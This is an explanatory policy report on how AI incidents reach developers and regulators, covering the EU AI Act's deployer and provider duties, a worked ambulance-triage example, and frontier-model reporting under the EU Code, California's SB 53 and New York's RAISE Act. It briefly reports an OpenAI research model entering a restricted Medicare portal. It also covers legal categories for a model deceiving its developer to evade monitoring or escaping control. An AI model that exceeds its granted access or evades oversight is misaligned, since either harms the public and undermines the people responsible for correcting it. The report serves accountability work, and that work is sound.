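# Incident reporting channels for AI systems to developers and national regulators

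## Who is told when an AI system causes harm

An incident reporting channel lets people who learn that a product has hurt or nearly hurt someone tell someone who can act on it. Aviation and medicine have had such channels for decades, but they are new for artificial intelligence. The two most important recipients are the company that built the system, which can change it, and a public authority, which can compel a change and warn others. Under a dual notification rule, the same incident is reported to both.

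*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes what happened in one case without such a rule. A 60-year-old man came to a Seattle emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating, and after he tried to escape, the hospital put him on an involuntary psychiatric hold. His blood held 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, against a normal maximum of 7.3. He had replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months after reading on ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, that bromide can replace chloride, a substitution probably meant for cleaning. He recovered over three weeks in hospital.

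The doctors who treated the man for bromism never saw his conversation with ChatGPT. They guessed from the dates that he had used one of two versions. When they put the question to the older one, its answer included bromide and gave no specific health warning. Only the man and OpenAI could have had a record of the original exchange, and only OpenAI could change how the model answers other users. Yet the case report records a call to Poison Control and none to OpenAI or any regulator. OpenAI did hear from a Live Science reporter. According to *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, a spokesperson responded by pointing to the terms of use, which tell users not to rely on the output as a sole source. The company also said its safety teams were working to reduce such risks, according to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*. In *His psychosis was a mystery*,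 Dolan (2025) rightly cautions that one case cannot establish causation and that nobody has verified the exchange. A working reporting channel would have made someone responsible for checking the log.

### Who sees what

The man in Seattle was a user who dealt with OpenAI directly. In many other settings there is a deployer in between, an organisation such as a hospital, employer or ambulance service that uses an AI system under its own authority. The provider is the company that develops the system or model and puts it on the market under its name. The national authority oversees both, for instance the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for medical devices or, in the European Union, the market surveillance authority that polices products.

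Acclarent added a machine-learning algorithm to TruDi, its navigation system for sinus surgery, after the product had been on the market for about three years. Before the change, according to Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Since then, it has received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. A single hospital would probably not have noticed this increase, which is the best argument for having a central recipient. The counts don't show whether the algorithm was to blame, because they cover periods of different lengths and don't include the number of operations. The maker is best placed to find out by examining the product.

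Makers have reasons to keep quiet about harm, because bad news reduces sales and invites lawsuits. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes how car manufacturers denied that defects existed or affected safety when the US road safety regulator investigated them. One manufacturer later recalled its cars for the same problems the regulator had identified. An AI provider may also be the only party that knows an incident happened. On 10 September 2026, OpenAI told an Australian agency that one of OpenAI's research models had entered a restricted Medicare statistics portal on 18 June (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*, 2026). *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI to…* (Kobie, 2026) reports that officials were furious at the delay.

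A regulator has powers that no customer has, and it can compare many firms, but it seldom has the logs or the model. Wei and Heim note that regulators sometimes avoid asking for reports that might make them look bad.

Deployers see the system in use, and *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that their records may reveal failures that the provider's tests did not anticipate. However, deployers may not be ready to use that knowledge. In Tanner's *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (2026), Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, describes a "standoff" between hospitals and the leading AI companies over who controls AI agents and answers for them. In November 2026, Marcus Schabacker of ECRI, a US patient-safety nonprofit, was still urging hospitals to decide how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI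 says it will work with the FDA to track how AI devices perform* (2026).

Unless directed elsewhere, users tend to complain to the organisation they deal with directly. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a faulty product told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% of the time and a government agency 10% of the time. For an AI product, users deal directly with the organisation that runs the app or website. If it does not pass the complaint on, the model's developer may never learn of the problem, and the regulator almost certainly won't.

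### From hazard to harm

Wei and Heim divide the path to an accident into four stages, and the bromide case fits them well. A hazard is a condition of the system itself. In this case, the model suggests bromide without a warning when asked for a chloride substitute. A situation arises when that condition meets the outside world, in this case a man who wanted to cut chloride from his diet. If the seller had refused his order, the result would have been a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. He ate the bromide, which made it a harm event.

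Researchers can discover a hazard before anyone is hurt, while patients and their doctors are more likely to encounter the harm. Near misses matter because they are much more common than injuries. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. Nobody knows whether AI incidents follow the same proportions, but if they do, a channel that accepts reports only after an injury will miss most of the evidence. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power collect near-miss reports systematically. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

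Organisations and laws define an AI incident differently. *Name it to tame it* explains that the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, uses "AI incident" for an event that results in actual harm and "AI hazard" for one that is potentially harmful, so a near miss counts as a hazard. The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a nonprofit, counts both harm and near harm as incidents. The legal definitions are narrower and differ from each other. The EU AI Act's "serious incident" requires harm that has happened, while California's SB 53 includes one kind of event that has not yet hurt anyone, a model deceiving its developer to get round controls.

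### Reports, complaints and public databases

The bromide case could have been reported in several ways. If the man had written to OpenAI to say that its chatbot had made him ill, that would have been a user complaint, which has no set form and which often no one is obliged to follow up. If the hospital had formally notified OpenAI or an authority of a poisoning, with dates and clinical findings, that would have been an incident report. The doctors' own test of ChatGPT could have been the basis for a flaw report. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, whether or not harm has followed.

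The case led to a public entry in the AI Incident Database, Incident 1166, which includes an abridged version of the doctors' article. No one is required to act on the entry.

Public databases have supplied much of what outsiders know about AI incidents. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) observes that most reporting still comes from voluntary initiatives. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before, according to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026). The OECD's monitor reached 435 in a single month at the start of 2026, Help Net Security reports in *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. Much of the gap between those figures must come from how the two sources collect and count incidents. The Incident Database takes submissions from the public, which editors filter. The OECD's monitor draws on a news service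 that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A rise in either count may reflect more harm, wider use of AI or more press interest. OECD's *AI Incidents* acknowledges that many incidents never become public, so the OECD treats media reports only as a starting point.

That limit also distorts the picture of who detects failures. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, sorted 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database by who had noticed them. Internal monitoring had caught 24, or 5%. The rest came to light through journalists, users, researchers, regulators or court cases. The 5% figure cannot show what share of failures companies catch, because a failure that a company finds and fixes quietly probably never enters the database,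 as Mumtaz and colleagues warn. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of production incidents in generative AI cloud services, where people reported 38.3% and automated monitors caught the others. Such incidents need not involve injury to anyone, so the two figures do not measure the same thing. They do suggest that public records miss much of what providers see, and that providers' monitors also miss a good deal.

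In August 2026, ECRI opened its existing health care problem-reporting network to AI errors, as Taylor (2026) reports in *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*. Reports made through this channel go first to ECRI rather than to the AI system's provider or the authority.

### Learning and accountability

People who design reporting systems want them to support both learning and accountability. Learning means finding out what went wrong so that it does not happen again, and accountability means holding someone responsible, with a penalty or correction if needed. Wei and Heim found that systems built for both are rare in practice because the two aims require conflicting designs. Learning requires many candid reports, including reports of one's own mistakes, which people offer more readily when no punishment follows. To hold someone responsible, investigators need names and evidence they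 can follow up.

The older industries mostly dealt with this by running separate systems. US aviation has had the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1975. Pilots and others report to NASA, which does not regulate airlines and removes identifying details. With certain exceptions, the aviation regulator cannot use the reports for enforcement. The system has received more than two million of them. Medicine relies more on mandatory reporting. By one estimate that Wei and Heim cite, device manufacturers acting under a legal duty file 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the FDA's central database. Public alerts and recalls come from product safety law.

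Neither mandatory nor voluntary reporting is obviously enough on its own for AI. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that voluntary reporting in health care missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. It recommends combining mandatory reports from organisations, voluntary reports from individuals and groups, and a simple way for the public to report incidents. That seems sensible, provided the officials who set fines do not receive the candid reports.

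China was the first to put incident reporting into AI law, with an August 2023 regulation that required providers of generative AI to open complaint channels for users and report illegal content to the government. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and as of July 2025 Wei and Heim found no other jurisdiction with a reporting mandate for general-purpose AI. California and New York have since passed reporting laws. By August 2026 *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 27 serious-incident reporting provisions in force outside the largest AI powers, some of which use deadlines from older sector-specific rules. India's guidelines follow the aviation approach by describing a national AI incident database in which reporting carries no threat of penalty.

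### The path of a report

A report passes through much the same steps whatever its purpose, and it can fail at any of them. The first is detection. Providers automatically filter their models' inputs and outputs, send suspicious exchanges for slower and more thorough checks, and search stored logs from time to time. Because these tools work on text, they could perhaps have flagged a question about replacing chloride, but they could not detect what the man ate for the next three months. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that some harms come to light only if the people affected report them.

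Reporting harm from an AI system depends on knowing where to send the report. Longpre and colleagues examined 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security bodies and incident databases, and found that many researchers did not know the available channels existed. Only three of the 12 accepted anonymous reports. Legislators can specify who must be told, as the EU did when it required deployers of high-risk AI systems to tell the provider of a serious incident and then the relevant authority. Another solution is a single contact point, such as the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes reports of anything from oil spills to railway accidents and forwards each to the right agency.

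The recipient then has to triage the reports, which means separating real incidents from false alarms, judging how severe they are and passing them to someone who can deal with them. If the threshold for reporting is too low, staff get too many product complaints to handle. AI incidents have no standard classification, which makes it hard to compare how different companies or countries rank them.

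To establish what happened and why, investigators need the conversation or action log, the exact version of the model, and a record of any changes the deployer made or safeguards it switched off. The doctors in Seattle had none of this. In US transport, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates serious accidents. It is a separate body with no regulatory power, so companies are more willing to cooperate with it. CSET wants a similar independent agency for AI.

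A correction removes the hazard through a repair, an update, a restriction on use, withdrawal from sale or recall from users. AI differs from most products, including ordinary software, because its faults are harder to fix. A programmer can often patch a security hole, but a model's harmful answers are a matter of probability, as Wei and Heim stress, and are much harder to remove from the model itself. The doctors got bromide as an answer when they asked, but someone who worded the question differently might not have.

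The final step is to warn others. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that models from different developers often share a weakness, so a trick that defeats one model's safeguards may defeat those of many others. They call for a way to route findings to everyone who may need to act. Longpre and colleagues found that organisations that receive a flaw report do not currently pass it on by default, and whoever discovers a common flaw has to write to each developer in turn. Their system, FLARE-AI, lets a reporter send one form to several developers, coordinating bodies and databases at once.

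## How a deployer notifies both the provider and the authority

The EU AI Act will require a deployer that identifies a serious incident with a high-risk AI system to tell both the provider and the market surveillance authority. The provider must then send the authority its own report, so the authority should hear about the same event from two organisations with different records and interests. High-risk systems are those used for a purpose the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring or emergency dispatch, and those that are part of a regulated product, such as a lift or a toy. The deployer's duty to notify does not apply yet, because in July 2026 EU legislators postponed it to December 2027 at the earliest.

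### What the deployer must do

Article 26(5), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, sets out the deployer's duties. The deployer routinely monitors the system according to the provider's instructions and sends the provider relevant information about its performance. It must also contact the authority about a suspected risk or a serious incident.

A deployer suspects a risk when it has reason to think the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions. It must then tell the provider or distributor and the authority "without undue delay", and stop using the system. This duty applies even if nobody has been hurt. For example, if an ambulance service's software keeps ranking callers with stroke symptoms too low, the service has good reason to suspect a risk even if dispatchers catch the mistake every time. It would not be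 a serious incident, because that requires actual harm.

Near misses can therefore reach the authority through this duty, but a service that reports a suspected risk has to work without the software from that moment. Some deployers will probably find it easier to conclude that a few errors do not amount to a risk.

After a serious incident, the deployer must immediately inform first the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authority. Article 26(5) does not expressly require the deployer to suspend the system after such an incident, but a death will usually give it reason to suspect a continuing risk, and it must then do so. The duty to suspend covers only risks that arise when staff follow the instructions, so it does not apply to incidents in which staff ignored them.

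Nothing in Article 26(5) allows the deployer to wait for the provider's reply before contacting the authority. The European Commission's September 2025 *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* defines "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer in that time, it counts as unreachable, and the deployer takes over the provider's reporting duties.

Police forces need not disclose sensitive operational data in their notifications. A person who uses an AI system privately is not a deployer, so the man who poisoned himself with bromide would have had no duty to report even if ChatGPT had been a high-risk system. Deployers must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, but when the system runs on the provider's servers, the provider may hold the only complete record.

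### What the provider must do

The amended Article 73 on the European Commission's *Article 73* page requires the provider to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. The deadline depends on the kind of harm.

| Kind of incident | When the provider must report | Latest day after becoming aware |
|---|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Immediately | 2 |
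| Death | As soon as it establishes or suspects a causal relationship | 10 |
| Any other serious incident | As soon as it establishes a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one | 15 |

A widespread infringement is a breach of EU law that harms the collective interests of people in several member states. Under the draft guidance, the two-day limit applies only if the infringement also qualifies as a serious incident.

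The time limits in the last column are maximums. A provider that knows on day 3 that its software probably caused an injury is late if it waits until day 15 to report. For a death, the provider must report as soon as it suspects that its software caused it.

The provider judges causation, which is the weakest point in the reporting chain. The 15-day limit applies "in any event", so a provider cannot delay its report indefinitely by continuing to analyse the incident. But the Act defines a serious incident as one in which the system directly or indirectly led to the harm, so a provider that denies the link can argue that there was no serious incident to report.

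The European Commission tries to narrow that loophole in its draft. An incident or malfunction counts as a cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened without it, and indirect causes count too. In one of the draft's examples, a system wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, so a doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to spot. The draft excludes harm from wrong and unexpected use or from unexpected errors by the people using the system. That exclusion gives providers another argument, because in most high-risk uses a human makes the final decision and may well have also made a mistake.

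A provider that lacks the facts can send an incomplete report first and a complete one later. Article 73 sets no deadline for the complete report. EU cybersecurity law, by contrast, requires a final report within a month of the main notification.

Once it has reported, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authority. The draft's list of relevant alterations includes:

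- software updates and configuration changes to the components involved in the incident
- overwriting training data or disabling monitoring tools
- changes to log files that make it harder to reconstruct what happened.

The rule matters more for AI than for most products because a provider can replace a hosted model overnight and leave nothing for an investigator to test, whereas a crashed car still exists after its maker redesigns the brakes. The provider only has to inform the authority, not get its permission, so the rule need not delay an urgent fix for longer than it takes to send a message. The rule would be stronger if it also required the provider to keep a working copy of the old version.

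The authority must take appropriate measures under the EU's product-surveillance regulation within seven days of receiving the provider's report. It must also notify the Commission immediately, whether or not it has acted. If the incident involves a breach of fundamental-rights law, the authority must inform the national bodies that enforce those rights.

The right authority to notify is sometimes the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus gave the AI Office exclusive supervision of AI systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same provider, and of AI systems within very large online platforms and search engines. The AI Office receives the serious incident reports for those systems. A deployer may not know whose model is in a product it bought, and so may not know which authority supervises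 that product.

### A death after an emergency call

Suppose an ambulance service uses software to rank emergency calls, which the Act lists as a high-risk use. On a Sunday evening, a man calls with jaw pain and shortness of breath. The software gives him a low priority, the ambulance takes 70 minutes, and the crew finds him dead. On Monday morning, a supervisor replays the call and sees the ranking. Assume that the high-risk duties are in force, that the software is not a medical device, and that the service became aware of the incident on Monday, which is day 0. A strict authority might count from Sunday, when the crew found him.

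On Monday the service reaches the provider by phone, then notifies the distributor and the authority. The supervisor suspects that the software would also rank similar callers too low, so the service suspends it and dispatchers go back to ranking calls by hand. The service saves the recording and the software's output.

On Tuesday, day 1, the provider finds in its logs that the software gave very little weight to jaw pain. It now suspects a causal relationship, so it sends the authority an incomplete report that day. It could report as late as Thursday of the following week, day 10, only if it took that long to suspect the relationship.

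By Wednesday the provider's engineers have a fix. Other ambulance services are still running the same version, and waiting could lead to another death. The provider tells the authority what it will change, stores a copy of the old version with its logs, and releases the update. The authority has until the following Tuesday, day 8, to take appropriate measures. The provider submits the complete report when it has finished its investigation.

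**The provider does not respond.** On Monday nobody at the provider answers the phone or the emails. The service notifies the distributor and the authority anyway, and suspends the software. By Tuesday 24 hours have passed, so under the draft guidance the provider counts as unreachable and the service takes over its duties under Article 73. The service already suspects that the ranking contributed to the death, so it must report at once. The final deadline is also day 10, counted from Monday, when the service became aware, not from Tuesday, when it took over the duty.

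The service must now investigate a product it did not build. It can search past calls for similar rankings and perhaps run test calls through the software. It cannot inspect or correct the model, so its only corrective action is to leave the software switched off. It also does not know who the other customers are, so only the distributor or the authority can warn them, and they must do so without knowing the cause.

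The rule against altering the system also works badly here. That duty has passed to the service, but if the software runs on the provider's servers, a routine update on Wednesday could replace the version that ranked the call, and the provider would not know it was destroying evidence.

Suppose the provider does not read its email until Friday, day 4. Under the draft guidance, the ten days run from the day the provider became aware, so it would have until day 14. Under Article 73 itself, they run from when "the provider or, where applicable, the deployer" became aware, so an authority could argue that they began on Monday. Neither text settles whether the service can now hand the investigation back. The provider should report on Friday in any case, because it has good reason to suspect a link.

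The authority hears of the death on Monday in both versions, which is the main benefit of requiring the deployer to notify it directly. If only the provider had to report, its silence would have left the authority unaware of the death until at least Friday. But the authority's seven-day limit for acting starts with a report under Article 73, not with the deployer's first notice. A service that wants a quick response should therefore say clearly on Tuesday that it is now reporting in the provider's place.

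Both versions depend on the supervisor replaying the call. If the service had blamed the death on a busy Sunday night, it would not have identified a serious incident, and nobody would have reported it.

### What applies in December 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the AI Act to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the old and new wording together. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, attributes the delay mainly to late technical standards and to member states being slow to set up their authorities. Article 26 is in Section 3, so no deployer has a duty under Article 26(5) yet.

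It is less clear whether Article 73 already binds providers. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* points out that the Omnibus deferral is limited to Chapter III, while Article 73 is in Chapter IX. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists incident reporting as in force since 2 August 2026 for AI in one group of regulated products, which includes lifts and toys. If that is right, the Omnibus, which was intended to give companies more time, brought the duty forward by a year for those products, because the original Act would have applied it to them only from August 2027. But according to *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the reporting duty starts together with the other high-risk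 duties, in December 2027 and August 2028.

The amended text mostly supports the central bank. Article 73 applies only to providers of high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines what counts as high-risk, is among the postponed provisions. Article 111(2) helps providers even more, because it now exempts high-risk systems that reached the market before "the date of application of Chapter III", unless their design changes significantly from that date on. Every system on sale in December 2026 reached the market before that date, since Chapter III does not apply until December 2027. So Article 73 is formally in force, but on the better reading it does not yet bind any provider.

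That reading could be disputed, because another section of Chapter III has applied since August 2025 and the exemption could be read as referring to that date. Neither the Commission nor a court appears to have settled this. A cautious provider that learned of a death today would report it, but an authority would struggle to punish one that did not.

The exemption will matter long after 2027 because, according to the explanatory text on EUR-Lex, it covers a type and model of system, not just the individual units already sold. A company that sells its first copy of a triage product in November 2027 could keep selling it to private ambulance firms for years without taking on the new duties, as long as it doesn't change the design. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the ambulance service in the example is a public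 body that bought its software before December 2027, the chain might not bind it until August 2030.

The Commission has not issued final guidance either, although the Act required it to do so by 2 August 2025. It missed that date and published a draft in September, with comments open until 7 November, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*. Later in November, the Commission still described the guidance as under preparation in its Omnibus proposal, which the Council of the EU published. Latvijas Banka still listed the guidance as a draft after the Omnibus had become law.

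Parts of the draft are unfinished. Several lists end in an ellipsis, and the paragraph on when to involve a notified body, the outside organisation that certifies some products, breaks off at a colon. The draft also treats machinery as subject to Article 73, but the Omnibus has since removed machinery from the Act's reporting rules and requires the Commission to write equivalent rules into machinery law by August 2028. The 24-hour rule for providers that don't respond appears only in this draft, so it suggests what the Commission intends but is not law.

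### Other notices for the same event

One failure can trigger several reporting duties. If an attacker tampered with the ambulance service's software and copied callers' details, the service might have to notify the data-protection authority within 72 hours. If it fell under NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, it would also have to send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. The software's maker might also have to report. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents affecting the security of products with digital elements since 11 September 2026. These duties already apply, whereas most of the AI Act's do not yet, but they do not cover the more ordinary case in which the software ranks a caller wrongly without having been attacked.

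To limit duplication, Article 73 requires the provider to report only breaches of fundamental-rights law under the AI Act when another EU law already requires an equivalent report. The same limit applies to medical devices. If the triage software were a medical device, the caller's death would be reported through the separate medical-device system, and Article 73 would apply only if the software had, for example, discriminated against callers from certain neighbourhoods.

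Article 73's exception to its reporting duty makes sense when another law puts an equivalent duty on the same provider, and the article limits the exception to that case. The European Commission's draft guidance goes further by treating all critical infrastructure, including water, gas and electricity, as covered by other laws, which leaves only rights breaches to report under Article 73. But those laws mainly bind the organisations that run the infrastructure, such as water utilities, and may not require the company that sold a utility its AI system to report anything. If the final guidance keeps the draft's approach, the two-day reporting limit for infrastructure will have very little effect in the sectors where it seems most useful. The utility would still report the failure, but to a cybersecurity or resilience authority, which may have no reason to ask whether other utilities use the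 same model.

### Provider first, both at once, or a single portal

Congress introduced dual notification for American hospitals in 1990, before the AI Act existed, and the details are now in a federal regulation, 21 CFR 803.30. When a medical device may have caused or contributed to a patient's death, the hospital must report to both the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 work days of learning of it. For a serious injury, the hospital reports only to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if it does not know who the manufacturer is. It does not have to report a malfunction that hurt nobody. The rule also covers nursing homes and outpatient clinics, but not doctors' offices.

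The American rule thus chooses between two designs by severity. The EU also uses both, but there the deployer reports a suspected risk to the provider and the authority at once, and a serious incident to the provider first and the authority right after. Ten work days is two weeks, so a US hospital could still be within its time limit for reporting a death after the EU provider's outer limit had passed. However, the US rule is in force, and hospitals have decades of practice with it. It did not help in the bromide case because ChatGPT is not a medical device.

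Notifying the provider first gets the report to the people who can explain and correct the failure, and it keeps weak reports away from an authority with few staff. But reports are lost when the provider doesn't respond or denies that its product was to blame. This can happen to reports of medical device injuries in the US, because the manufacturer forwards them to the FDA only if it decides that the device may have contributed. Hospitals also send the FDA a yearly summary of what they reported, so the agency has another chance to notice an injury, though possibly many months later. The EU avoids most of this loss by requiring the deployer to notify the authority as well, but a busy manager who has already spoken to the provider at length may assume that the problem is being handled and never write to the authority.

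Notifying the provider and the authority at the same time is the better design for deaths and for hazards that could affect many users. The authority can compare two accounts, and neither recipient can hide the report from the other. But the deployer's reports will often lack detail, since a deployer can describe what happened but seldom why. This design also fails when the deployer does not recognise an incident. Only an estimated tenth of the reports in the FDA's database come from hospitals and others who are not manufacturers. That figure understates what hospitals contribute, because some of the manufacturers' reports must have begun with a call from a hospital. Still, it suggests that a legal duty on the deployer does not by itself produce many direct reports.

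Discrimination is especially hard for deployers to recognise. An employer whose hiring software rejects qualified women sees only its own applicants, perhaps a few dozen, and may notice nothing unusual. The provider could find the pattern by checking results across all its customers. Under the draft guidance, a rights breach is reportable only if it interferes significantly with people's rights on a large scale. Each employer could reasonably conclude that its few cases don't meet that threshold, in which case nobody would report the pattern.

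A single portal, like the National Response Center in the United States, would let a deployer report an incident without knowing which body to notify. This would help an ambulance service that does not know whether the national authority or the AI Office oversees its software, or whether to notify a cybersecurity team as well. A portal could also record the time of each report, which would prevent disputes about who knew what and when.

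The US National Response Center forwards reports to public agencies, so a similar channel for AI would also have to send a copy to the provider. FLARE-AI shows that this is feasible. The main weakness of a single channel is that one mistake can lose a report completely. If a clerk files a reported death as a staffing problem, neither the provider nor the right authority hears about it, whereas if the deployer sends two separate notices, both would have to go astray. People may also assume that one call meets all their reporting duties. A company that reports a chemical release to the National Response Center may still have to notify state and local emergency bodies itself. For high-risk AI, a portal that copies the provider and the authority simultaneously would probably lose the fewest reports, provided that deployers can still contact either of them directly.

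All three designs begin with an organisation that knows something went wrong, and that organisation often depends on a member of the public to tell it. In the European Commission's consumer poll, most people went to the retailer or service provider, and at most 36% of cases can have reached the manufacturer or a government agency. People may behave differently after a death, but a complaint about high-risk AI will probably go to the deployer's personnel department or complaints desk. Staff there may not know that software played any part in the decision, and unless someone has told them to ask, the complaint will stay with them.

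## What frontier model developers must report, to whom and how fast

The developer of a frontier model can run into a serious problem before any deployer or member of the public has used the model, because its engineers train and test it and often use early versions in their own work. Legislators have therefore put some reporting duties directly on developers, so that reporting doesn't depend on a hospital or employer noticing that something is wrong. The duties in the EU and California already apply, and New York's start on 1 January 2027. The US federal government issued its own demand in October 2026.

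### The European Union

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These providers must track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Where appropriate, they must also report to national authorities. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone it.

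The Act gives no number of days. Those come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that providers can sign and then use to show that they comply with the Act. Under Commitment 9 of its Safety and Security chapter, a provider must send its initial report within:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
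- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law.

The limits of 2, 10 and 15 days match those for high-risk systems in Article 73. The five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches goes further than the Act, whose definition of a serious incident does not mention them. Under this limit, signatories should tell the AI Office about stolen weights even if nobody has misused them yet. A provider that has not signed the Code must still report serious incidents, but it could argue that a theft with no further consequences is not one.

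After the initial report, the provider sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The root cause analysis can wait for these later reports, so the short deadlines do not force providers to guess at the cause. The European Commission has published a template for the reports, but it has no field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. The law firm act legal would have expected such a field, which would stop officials from mistaking a provider's early impression for its conclusion.

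The Code's incident commitment does not require a provider to report near misses, however many there are, if no serious incident occurs. When near misses form a pattern that the provider can reasonably connect to a serious incident, it includes data on them in its report.

Article 78 of the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information in the reports. The Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal is not sure this will hold in practice. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for providers that fail to report. The Commission has been able to impose them since August 2026.

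### California

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Neither Mistral AI in France nor Cohere in Canada is estimated to have reached that level, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, so for now the law mostly affects American and Chinese companies.

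A developer must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of four things:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without authorisation, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

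A risk counts as "catastrophic" only if the model contributes materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

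Most of the harm that AI systems are known to have done falls well short of this. The bromism case would not have qualified, because it harmed one person and nobody had lost control of ChatGPT. Sixty people poisoned in sixty separate conversations would probably not qualify either. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* summarises a comparison of SB 53 with the EU AI Act by Gomez and colleagues. They found no mechanism for adding up related incidents that are each too small to report, no duty to report near misses, and no way to escalate a case because the harm would be irreversible.

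The developer must report the incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal database. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report can be very short, covering the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description and whether the developer was using the model internally. A developer that learns more later may amend the report but does not have to, whereas a provider following the EU Code must keep sending updates.

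Members of the public can report through the same mechanism. The Office must review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review reports from the public. Few outsiders could fill in the form convincingly, since they would have to explain why an event met a definition that depends on the developer's internal controls. The public channel will probably be most useful to people who know the developer well, such as contractors and outside testers.

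SB 53 also requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to send the Office summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set themselves. The summaries give the state some idea of what a company is worried about before any incident has happened. The EU's incident rules have no direct equivalent. Only staff with a specific need to know may see the summaries.

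Incident reports and risk summaries are exempt from California's public-records law, so journalists cannot obtain them by request. The Office or the Attorney General may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. From 1 January 2027, the Office must publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information. This report will be hard to write because so few companies train models of this size that a description detailed enough to be useful could identify the developer.

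California's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, while the EU's maximum for a company with $10 billion in turnover would be $300 million. The California penalty also applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no fine under SB 53 if they fail to do so.

### New York

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended, final version on 27 March 2026. The amendments brought it close to SB 53, with the same computing and revenue thresholds and the same four kinds of critical safety incident. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* also lists the same four items for an incident report. As in California, members of the public can report incidents too.

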